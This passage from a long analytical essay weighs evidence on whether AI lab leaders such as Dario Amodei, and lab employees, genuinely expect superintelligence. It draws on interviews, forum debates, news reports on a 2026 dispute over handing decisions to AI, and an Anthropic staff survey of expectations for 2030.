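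Researchers at frontier labs also seem less skeptical of explosive growth than academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports this difference among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. The interviewees offered several explanations. A former lab researcher attributed it to watching progress up close and seeing old objections proved false. Some lab staff said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. Skeptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Only the skeptics' explanation supports the hype hypothesis, and the interviews can't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

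The journalist Garrison Lovely tried another test in late 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the tech industry, its richest executives should do plenty of it. He collected their public statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia grew in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also noted that Google, OpenAI and Meta had opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, which would be odd if they wanted regulation. An employee at a leading AI company told him that they had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and that the concern was usually genuine.

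Huang's success shows that a company can sell AI without warning of doom, but different companies may need different pitches. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, while a young lab has to persuade investors that it is building something unprecedented. Lovely accepted part of this. A commenter suggested that Altman had played up existential risk while doing so won OpenAI support, then stopped when it no longer did. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

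Both Lovely and the lab employee argued against the hype hypothesis by noting that leaders grew quieter about extinction as their companies grew richer, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. But by October 2026 the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI had become more dire, as Alexander acknowledges, and both companies were considering trillion-dollar share offerings, according to Serazio. Defenders of the labs can no longer rely on the old pattern, but they can point to the content of the newer appeals, which include proposals to slow AI progress together. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they have less reason to welcome a proposal to delay it.

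### Selective cynicism

Safety researchers have their own version of the suspicion about money. In June 2025 Joe Rogero published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, which advises people who want AI to go well not to work at one, partly because the pressure to advance the technology can distort everything employees think, do and say. One commenter wrote that the labs were only pretending to try to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Another disagreed, expecting successful alignment to look like the normal deep-learning work the labs already do.

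The critic answered that people have non-technical reasons to want to believe this, because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs without guilt. The critic would assume that convenience had probably persuaded anyone who believed it, if they knew nothing else about the person. The other commenter called this "selective cynicism". They had heard people explain theoretical alignment research the same way, by saying that mainstream deep learning is hard and competitive while alignment offers a fun research job at a nonprofit, and they found the explanation unconvincing in both cases.

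The charge of selective cynicism is that safety researchers doubt lab staff too readily, when they would excuse the same incentives in themselves. This is the opposite of the argument that they believe lab staff too readily, but one researcher could make both mistakes, by taking an engineer's word that superintelligence is coming and then attributing the engineer's confidence about controlling it to salary.

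If we distrust convenient beliefs, we should ask who finds each belief convenient. A lab engineer has a motive to think that AI is powerful and that alignment is going well, but not that the work is dangerous. Someone at a safety nonprofit does have a motive to believe in the danger, because it makes their job important. So, other things being equal, a lab engineer's warning that we may lose control of AI is better evidence of conviction than the same warning from a safety researcher. We should also give academics' doubts less weight. A professor told Field and colleagues that skepticism is part of the culture of academia, and a PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion there risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

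The same standard can discount some people's opinions more than others', because they have different amounts of money at stake. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it. Few nonprofit researchers have that much money depending on their opinions.

A survey should still count an engineer as a believer in superintelligence even if their salary led them to that belief. The salary matters if the engineer would drop the belief as soon as acting on it required a sacrifice.

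### What researchers knew in 2022

Safety researchers may have underestimated machine-learning researchers before. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a Stanford postdoc, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 from papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and added five, generally more senior, whose opinions on safety seemed particularly useful. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains the first eleven conversations released, including those with the five. Gates had emailed these people cold, paid them, and talked with each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, giving reasons for concern and asking for their reactions. The *AI Risk Discussions* website later added many more transcripts and an analysis.

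A commenter on the first release said that people in AI safety, when asked what AI researchers think about AGI, often had no clear idea and said something like "I'm not sure they've thought about it much". The commenter took the transcripts as evidence that many AI researchers did know the arguments, and that many had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The commenter worried that the safety field had become insular.

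Gates's reply largely supported the assumption the commenter had attacked. Most interviewees had not thought much about the future beyond fifty years or heard of AI alignment. The five researchers Gates had specially chosen had thought unusually hard about these topics, as expected from how they were selected, and they made up nearly half of the first eleven transcripts. In the full set, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. About three-quarters said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI, and more expected it in 50 to 200 years than within 50.

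The safety researchers' guess was roughly right about conference authors but wrong about the five senior people interviewed. If the leading researchers at the labs resembled those five, an outsider who judged the labs by the wider profession would have underestimated how seriously they took superintelligence, even in 2022. Five hand-picked interviewees are too few to establish that resemblance.

The interviews also bear on the claim that people who know more worry more. Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour of argument apparently affected many people who had not sought it out, although the 51% figure doesn't show that all of them became more worried.

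ICML, where Gates found some of the interviewees, has since scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. All the current lab researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues had engaged with the idea of AI automating AI research, and they said they discussed it regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A safety researcher who still assumes that lab researchers haven't thought about this is several years out of date. But now that AGI is "in the water supply", lab researchers may have thought about the idea without being convinced by it.

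### What this says about capabilities staff

Much of the evidence for sincere concern comes from people whose sincerity was already relatively easy to believe. Paul Christiano, who is on Alexander's list of former insiders who left to work on AI risk, had been on OpenAI's safety team. The lab employee who answered the outsider didn't say which team they were on. Lovely's source was describing the founders of AI companies, whose views are a poor guide to those of the engineers they hired later.

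Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a better example. In September 2026 he put his name to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), alongside academics and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper addresses the question Bostrom framed in terms of optimization power and recalcitrance, using a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held it back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

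Pachocki and his co-authors stress that the evidence is preliminary, and that a shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration. But they treat human extinction as a possible extreme outcome, and they list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that might arrive early. This is very close to the nanotechnology that Mowshowitz learned not to bring up, and the head of research at a leading lab can now sign a paper that mentions it. That is strong evidence against the view that only safety teams take such possibilities seriously, though it concerns one very senior person.

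The interviews by Field and colleagues are more useful for less senior researchers, though they have limits. They spoke to seven current and four former research scientists from frontier labs but don't say which teams these people worked on. They found participants through publications and workshops on related subjects, recommendations, and contacts from an AI safety training program, so the group had probably thought about self-improving AI more than most. Of the 182 people they invited, 157 did not take part. The share of all invitees who held the majority's view, that automated AI research is among the most urgent risks, could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 157 agreed, to 97%, if all of them did.

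Perhaps the most informative description of ordinary colleagues came from a current lab researcher in the study, who said that even people at the labs who are "not believers in AGI or something" still discuss these questions at work because the people at the top encourage it. Such colleagues have at least considered superintelligence, contrary to what a critic might imagine, but a safety researcher who overhears the discussion would be wrong to count everyone in it as a believer. The study provides even less evidence about staff like Dana, since all the lab interviewees were research scientists and none of them kept the clusters running or sold subscriptions.

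## What the heads of the labs appear to believe

Dana never writes down what she thinks about superintelligence. The heads of the labs publish essays and give long interviews about it, but their beliefs can still be hard to judge. People who have read the same essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagree about whether he believes in superintelligence at all. Most of these people are in or near the AI safety community, so unless they mean different things by "superintelligence", some of them have misjudged the lab leader who has written most about it.

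### The case that Amodei doesn't believe in it

In April 2026 RobertM, a developer and administrator of LessWrong, argued there that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence, and that many people deal with Anthropic on the false assumption that he does. He used "believe" to mean, roughly, thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would bring large gains in the power to steer the world and that it is practical to build. This definition combines the first and third senses of taking superintelligence seriously, so someone could lack this belief and still expect AI to beat every human expert by 2027.

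Some of RobertM's evidence is old. In 2013, Holden Karnofsky brought Amodei as one of two science advisers to a strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). RobertM picked out one remark that he thought nobody with his own concept of superintelligence would make, but he conceded that the transcript as a whole doesn't strongly support his claim. He also thought a passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as first author, was suggestive, but he acknowledged that it was an academic publication.

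The 2017 evidence is more substantial. On a panel at an effective altruism conference, Amodei said that AI doesn't have to learn all of human morality. He suggested that we may only need systems that "perform particular engineering tasks" and leave the world in a better place, rather than a sovereign that decides how to set up society. RobertM allowed that some of Amodei's remarks on the panel could come from someone who shares RobertM's own concept of superintelligence. But he didn't think they could come from someone who had asked how to reach a safe level of AI and then stop, without crossing a dangerous threshold or letting anyone else cross it. RobertM inferred this from what Amodei didn't say, and people leave a lot out of panel discussions.

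RobertM also reported that several Anthropic employees had confirmed to him, in his paraphrase, that Amodei was less convinced of superintelligence than they were. No employee had objected that Amodei does expect to live to see advanced nanotechnology and Dyson spheres, vast structures for capturing a star's energy. A commenter had formed the same impression, mostly from talking to Anthropic staff.

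These employees presumably know Amodei's views better than outsiders do. But they may be unusually convinced themselves, since they are the ones who talk to LessWrong administrators, so Amodei could be less convinced than they are and still be very convinced. If they are right, though, anyone who judges Anthropic's staff by its chief executive's essays will underestimate how convinced at least some of them are.

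### What more intelligence would buy

The essay at the center of the dispute is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024. In it he describes "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

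He rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. To find the truth in between, he borrows the economic concept of the marginal return to a factor of production. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a research project gains little from more intelligence once something else is holding it up. The other limits he lists include the speed of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and physics.

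An AI that thinks faster must still wait for experiments, which limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes ten years, six spent thinking and four spent waiting for one experiment after another. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks. The drug still takes a little over four years, so progress is only about 2.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only another three weeks.

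If the AI is also so good at choosing experiments that it needs only a tenth as many, the waiting falls to about five months, and progress is about 22 times faster than before. People who expect superintelligence to have drastic effects generally expect something like this second case.

One commenter on RobertM's post argued that the point where more intelligence stops helping is probably far above us, since people already differ greatly in ability even though every human mind runs on three pounds of tissue and about 20 watts. The commenter also noted that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and argued that once we know the laws, experiments mostly save computation. Others objected that biology is full of facts that nobody could derive from the laws alone, such as what a dog is. The first commenter agreed, but doubted that a superintelligence would need anywhere near as many experiments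 as we do.

Amodei partly agrees with RobertM. He says in a footnote that AI could help choose better experiments, and he expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time. He also thinks more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. But he differs from RobertM in another footnote, where he writes that powerful AI will probably create even more powerful AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine" because the other limits will still apply.

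Amodei made the same argument in an interview with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence" and doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some of these problems than 100 million geniuses. He found talk of using a moon's worth of computation to build an AI god a little sensationalistic, though he thought AI would be the biggest thing that ever happened to humanity.

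Few people give earlier dates for powerful AI than Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls its arrival a turbulent and inevitable rite of passage for the species, and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027. He says powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. He also says AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

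So Amodei clearly takes superintelligence seriously in the second sense if his country of geniuses counts as superintelligence.

### How others read the same words

Several commenters thought the AI Amodei describes obviously counts as superintelligence. One checked the definitions from Bostrom, the LessWrong wiki and Wiktionary, along with a talk by Yudkowsky, and found that they all describe something much smarter than humans and that none requires it to change the world at any particular speed. The commenter asked why RobertM hadn't simply said that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does.

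The commenter is right by Bostrom's definitions, since millions of geniuses thinking at least ten times as fast as humans would be both a speed superintelligence and a collective one. RobertM admitted that he was using the word sloppily, for a bundle of beliefs that includes very fast and almost magical results, and said he would happily use a better term. But he thought a different word would not remove the disagreement, because in his view the achievements Amodei forecasts are not what you would get from a superintelligence.

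Another commenter suggested that the disagreement could be about how intelligent a machine can become, how strongly the world resists change, or whether people and AIs would choose to hold back. The commenter guessed that RobertM and Amodei differ mainly on the second. Amodei's interview with Douthat gives some support to the third as well. He said that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go off to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society, but he didn't consider that the problem his company was trying to solve. He said that improving human society "in a human and humane way" has a maximum speed.

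That remark makes his forecasts harder to interpret. When Amodei predicts that AI could defeat most diseases in five to ten years, he could be estimating the most that intelligence can do, or the most it can do while obeying the law and gaining people's acceptance. He blurs the two himself in a footnote responding to readers who will find his predictions tame. He says that tame is good for society because people can handle only so much change at once, which is a reason to want slow change but little evidence about whether faster change is possible.

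One commenter thought Amodei might have censored himself since 2017 because talking about superintelligence uses up political capital. Amodei comes close to confirming such a motive when he says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage because it makes people take the claims less seriously. He adds that he objects to the tone, not to the idea that the technologies are possible or likely. RobertM agreed that Amodei sometimes communicates strategically, but thought the essay gave his real view because it followed so naturally from what he had said in 2017.

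The most unusual reading came from a commenter who thought Amodei feels responsible for the AI he plans to build but leaves anything far beyond it to the people and AIs who will be around when it becomes possible. On this reading, he neither disbelieves in superintelligence nor hides a belief in it, but would consider speculating about it now an irresponsible distraction from the problems in front of him.

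Another commenter gave a consistent account, describing Anthropic's culture as one where people don't make confident public claims about speculative things. The commenter also recalled Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has worked at Anthropic, saying that building something massively superhuman would obviously be extremely dangerous, "So don't do that."

Amodei's own timetable is a problem for this reading. If AI may be building its successors without human help in a year or two, the later people will be the same people as now.

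Some of Amodei's harshest critics accept that he takes superintelligence seriously. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, discusses Amodei's essay with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI. Shapira takes it for granted that Amodei expects a superintelligent takeoff within a couple of years. He is angry about the "missing mood" because he thinks anyone who expected that should sound terrified. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise treats "powerful AI" as Amodei's name for superintelligence in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, and criticizes Anthropic for racing toward it.

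RobertM could explain the missing mood by saying that Amodei expects something less drastic than Shapira does. Shapira could answer that an army of geniuses able to overpower the world's militaries is drastic enough to warrant alarm. Both want Amodei to be more alarmed, but they would need different arguments to persuade him. If RobertM is right, someone has to convince Amodei that intelligence far above ours would do far more than he thinks, whereas if Shapira is right, the argument should be about whether anyone can control such an army.

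### Evidence that would separate the readings

If Amodei is being tactful, he should sound more extreme in private than in public. A few private statements have come out, including a 2022 internal memo in which he put the chance that AGI leads to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces parts of a Washington Post investigation that quotes the memo. In June 2026 he publicly put the chance that AI causes civilization to collapse at 10 to 25 percent, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview.

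The two estimates were made four years apart and describe slightly different disasters, but they are close enough to suggest that he isn't hiding much about the danger. The memo is also strong evidence against the hype hypothesis in his case, because he wrote it for colleagues and it became public only through court records.

The best private evidence on the size of the effects comes from a long article in The Information, which 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026) retells in Chinese. Anthropic's economists used rough models to estimate what a "singularity" would do to the American economy. A slow one might add half a percentage point to annual growth and leave employment fairly steady, while a fast one might add four points and raise unemployment considerably. Amodei reportedly said this was about what he had in his head.

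Four extra percentage points of growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, though still far short of Dyson spheres. An economy that would otherwise grow at 2% a year would double in about 12 years instead of 35. If the account is accurate, Amodei privately expects roughly what he predicts in public, which counts against the idea that he tones down his forecasts for outsiders. But this is weak evidence, because it is a single remark, retold in another language, about models that their own makers considered crude.

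An older story suggests stronger belief. According to the same account, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI delayed a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft for months in 2019 because they worried that GPT-3, which hadn't finished training, might become uncontrolled AGI. Delaying that much money when the company was nearly out of cash is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, but it is evidence of his views on AGI and its dangers, not on what lies beyond AGI.

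The other story comes from *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It reports that a slide in a product presentation from several years ago, which came out in a lawsuit, summed up the future Anthropic hoped to build as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". That sounds much more like RobertM's superintelligence than like anything in Amodei's essays. But the slide could have been somebody's joke, and nothing in the report ties the phrase to Amodei himself.

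We would learn more from a direct question than from any of this. An interviewer could ask Amodei how long an AI far above the human level would need to develop self-replicating nanotechnology, setting aside laws, ethics and public opinion. If he said several decades, RobertM would be right about him. If he said a year or two but that we shouldn't let it happen that fast, then he believes in superintelligence and wants to restrain it. If he said that he doesn't find such questions useful, he would sound like the man who leaves superintelligence to later people. He could still answer tactfully rather than candidly, so his answer should be compared with internal documents from the same period.

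Amodei's opposition to selling advanced chips to China is weak evidence about whether he believes in superintelligence. RobertM cited the political harm this position does him as evidence that he really worries about misuse of AI, particularly by authoritarian governments. A commenter replied that this didn't seem very relevant to belief in superintelligence. Amodei could indeed worry about misuse whether he expected AI to be like 50 million geniuses or like a god.

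### The argument over handing decisions to AI

RobertM had accused Amodei of believing too little in superintelligence, but in November 2026 rivals seemed to think he trusted it too much. On November 25, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Executives elsewhere were pushing back. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

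Her sources were people familiar with discussions inside the company. Their accounts are evidence that some of its staff have thought past AGI, because people don't form a view about whether a superintelligence should govern unless they think there may be one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, and that not everyone who expects the handover thinks it is good. An employee could therefore believe in superintelligence and also dread it.

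The evidence about Amodei himself is weaker. Mills cited his February statement that we will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". A reliable self-driving car would fit that description without being superintelligent. She also cited the passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* where AI systems distribute resources among people. Amodei offered that as one of several guesses about a distant economy, alongside a large basic income, and said all of them had "tons of possible problems". In the same essay, he said he was not proposing to replace judges with AI.

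Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he opposes AI governing society but was open, with limits, to AI completing many tasks from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

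He then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he said they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products or taking seriously the difficult questions behind the slogans. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans.

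Here one lab leader applies the overestimation claim to others. Amodei is better placed than a forum commenter to know what rival executives think, but he was also defending a company that had gone public six days earlier. Everybody in the argument had reasons to praise human control whatever they believed. According to Mills, some executives privately feared that talk of a handover was feeding a public backlash. An executive would tell the public that humans should stay in charge whether he expected a superintelligence in 2028 or a better office assistant, so the statement is very weak evidence of which he expects.

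Amodei's remarks about self-improvement are more informative, because he had less need to make them. He wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that creates new versions of itself, and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's model, to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. Castro reports that Amodei feared AI could then advance faster than people could control it or adapt to it.

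In 2017 RobertM would have complained that Amodei ignored the threshold at which AI development escapes our control. By November 2026 Amodei was discussing that threshold in public. In the June interview he had still described self-improvement as a continuous process with no single moment when it suddenly gets out of control, which is compatible with the later warning but considerably calmer. He is no longer leaving the whole problem to people in the future, perhaps because he changed his mind or because progress in the models has made it part of what he regards as his job.

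Anthropic's CEO has still not said where the limit should be. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) sets his warning beside the filing for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company told investors that each new Claude model directly accelerates the development of the next. He had called for time before the November argument began. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him in September saying that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. This suggests he thinks the danger changes at some level of capability, though that level could be well below a Machine God.

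### Altman, Hassabis and the others

Altman's most explicit statement about superintelligence may also be his oldest. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. By April 2026 he was comparing AI both to the "ring of power" and to electricity or the internet, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026). Electricity changed nearly everything, but it took decades and has no intelligence of its own, so the second comparison fits someone who expects a very useful technology at least as well as someone who expects a superintelligence.

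The table sorts statements by Altman, Amodei and others according to the senses of seriousness that each supports.

| Who and when | Statement | Senses it supports | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Possible; dangerous | TIME |
| Altman, September 2026 | Increasingly autonomous systems could make decisions that people no longer understand or control | Dangerous | Castro |
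| Altman, November 2026 | Gradually handing society's future to AI is a terrible idea | Possible, by implication | Castro |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Backed calls for more caution as concern grew about recursive self-improvement | Dangerous | Castro |
| Musk, February 2025 | AI will be far smarter than humans, with a 20% chance of annihilation | Possible; dangerous | TIME |
| Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors" | Possible; effects far beyond human experts | Mills |
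| Wang, November 2026 | We should not accept a handover of society to AI | Possible, by implication | The Straits Times |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI smarter than Nobel laureates may be one or two years away | Possible; expected within a stated time | Amodei |
| Amodei, November 2026 | AI that builds its successors too autonomously could outrun human control | Dangerous; perhaps effects far beyond human experts | Castro |

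Lab leaders talk about danger much more readily than about what a superintelligence would do. Only Musk's remark about Labradors clearly supports the third sense, the one RobertM cares about most. A leader can warn that AI may escape control while picturing something no smarter than a very capable hacker. A safety researcher who hears that warning and assumes the leader shares their picture of superintelligence may be mistaken. None of these statements shows by itself that a leader's beliefs shape anyone's work.

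The views of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are harder to determine than Altman's, because his support for caution doesn't show what he wants to be cautious about. Lab leaders' signatures on the statement *Pacing the Frontier* leave the same question open. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed to a recent conversation in which Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about dates and speed, and thought it clear that both believed in superintelligence. Another commenter said that Hassabis was an early enthusiast for the singularity but had never explicitly said, as head of DeepMind, that he was aiming for superintelligence. That commenter admitted relying mainly on a chatbot's answer.

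There is less evidence of what Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft believe. In the reports on the November argument, Wang spoke for Meta and Suleyman for Microsoft, and an AI chief may well be more convinced about superintelligence than the chief executive who hired him. Zuckerberg's older remark that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid is evidence that he doesn't take superintelligence seriously in the fifth sense, but he could think it harmless and still expect it soon.

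Company heads have become more willing to use the word "superintelligence". In August 2026 they were sending Washington rival plans for it and arguing over whether to spread it or contain it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A leader who avoided the word in 2024 to seem sensible had much less reason to do so by 2026. As with talk of AGI, using the word is now weaker evidence of what someone believes.

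The commenter who thought Amodei leaves superintelligence to later people suspected that nearly all heads of AI companies do the same, with Musk as a possible exception. In this view, each plans for AI up to some level and treats anything more capable as science fiction, and they differ mainly in where they set that level. This is a guess, but if it is right, Amodei plans for more capable AI than most of his rivals do, and anyone persuaded by RobertM's doubts about him should doubt the others more.

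## What lab staff say in surveys and interviews

Unlike their chief executives, most lab employees never write down what they expect from AI, so learning their views requires asking them. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees and compared their answers with those of 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

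People who think critics give lab staff too little credit are likely to cite that figure. It is good evidence that high expectations of AI extend well beyond a few company leaders, but much weaker evidence about what staff think of superintelligence.

### Who answered Anthropic's poll

The poll ran from 9 to 12 August and covered every department, according to 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study. This gives it a big advantage over interviews, which have mostly been with researchers. If two-thirds of the people who answered were engineers and researchers, and all of them said yes to the Nobel question, then about 73% of the others must also have said yes for the total to reach 91%. So many of the recruiters, accountants and other staff who answered must share the expectation with the people who train the models.

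Most employees didn't answer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the 1,334 who answered were about a quarter of the company, or somewhat more if it was much smaller in August. Someone bored by the future of AI has an obvious reason to ignore a poll about it. The staff answers were unweighted, so if enthusiasts answered more often than their colleagues, 91% is too high for the company as a whole.

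The respondents also knew that their employer was asking. An engineer who owns Anthropic shares and has spent years hearing that powerful AI is close would find it easy to say yes.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The reported percentages exclude them, so the 39% is a share of the people who had an opinion. As a share of the whole sample, it would be between 31% and 34%. Anthropic's staff could not answer "don't know", so those who were unsure had to pick an answer or skip the question. Some of the 91% had probably never thought about the question before the survey.

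The staff and the public roughly agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed about what it would be able to do over the next four years. The public's expectations may be rising. When the polling firm Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points in about a month.

### How far a Nobel-level discovery is from superintelligence

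An AI that made a Nobel-level discovery would have matched the best human scientists in one field, perhaps only once, whereas a superintelligence would have to greatly outperform them in nearly every field. A program can also excel at one scientific problem and be useless for others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can't do unrelated work such as running a company.

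The survey's wording is also open to different readings. Sacher and colleagues listed eight tasks, from everyday email to the Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. They told respondents to ignore whether any company would use it that way. But most skilled scientists never make a Nobel-level discovery, so it isn't obvious what matching a professional at that task means. Respondents might picture either a machine that settles the great questions of physics or one that is about as good as a good physicist.

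Dana would have said yes, since the medical advances she expects could easily include work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" is a more demanding idea than the one in the poll, because it has to be smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. RobertM, the LessWrong developer who doubts that Amodei believes in superintelligence, thinks even that falls short of it. An employee who agreed with either Amodei or RobertM could also have answered yes.

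The poll is more useful as an upper limit on how many respondents expect superintelligence by 2030. Anyone who does should also expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. The 9% who said no therefore don't expect superintelligence by 2030, and at most 91% of respondents do. The poll doesn't set a minimum, because in principle all of the 91% could expect a very good scientific assistant and no more.

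The employees' answers about their own jobs lower the maximum share who could expect superintelligence by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's respondents thought that AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. The average answer was 75% of working time among the staff and 28% among the workers. But a large minority of the staff thought that more than a fifth of their job would still be beyond AI. It's hard to see how they could also expect a machine that greatly outperforms the best human minds at nearly everything by the same date. A few might have been thinking of work that needs a human body, or of customers who insist on meeting a person. The rest must expect superintelligence after 2030 or not at all.

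So probably not much more than half of respondents expected superintelligence by 2030, and the share could have been far lower. A safety researcher who assumed that nearly everyone at Anthropic expected it by then would have overestimated the share, even though Anthropic has the strongest reputation of any lab for believing in superintelligence. It would have been a much bigger mistake to assume that the staff thought of AI as office software.

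### What the growth figures mean

The strongest hint that Anthropic's staff expect drastic effects comes from Sacher and colleagues, who put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the American economy would be growing in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At 17.1%, the economy would double about every four and a half years (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*).

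This number is startling next to Amodei's. He reportedly thought a fast singularity would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which would bring the total to perhaps 6%. Several employees told RobertM that Amodei was less convinced of superintelligence than they were, and the model appears to support their account.

But nobody asked the employees about growth. The model calculated their growth forecast from their answers to questions about tasks and time. The public's figure is a reason to be careful with the employees' figure. American growth has usually been 2% or 3% a year, and it would be strange if the typical American expected twice that. More likely, the model turns fairly modest answers from both groups into large numbers. Many of the staff would probably be surprised by the growth forecast attributed to them.

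The gap between the two groups is harder to dismiss, since both sets of answers went through the same model. According to 박정환, beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute more to that gap in the model than anything else. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. People learn how much time AI saves by using the tools, so an employee could give every one of those answers without thinking about superintelligence.

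Their daily work would certainly encourage such answers. In an August 2025 Anthropic study of how its engineers and researchers used AI, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive as a result. The study covered 132 engineers and included 53 long interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, whose headline quotes one of them about coming to work to put themselves out of a job. Zhou reports that a year later the company's AI agents were logging six times as many working hours as its people, though the agents spent most of their time waiting for a human to reply. Zhou also reports that Claude was writing over 80% of the code that went into the company's repository.

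Staff outside the technical teams have seen the same thing. By May 2026 they were each using AI for coding about 90 times a month, up from twice a month the previous August. One salesperson spent three or four hours building a dashboard that would once have taken engineers days. Someone who had just done that would probably give a high number if asked in a survey how much of their job AI could do by 2030.

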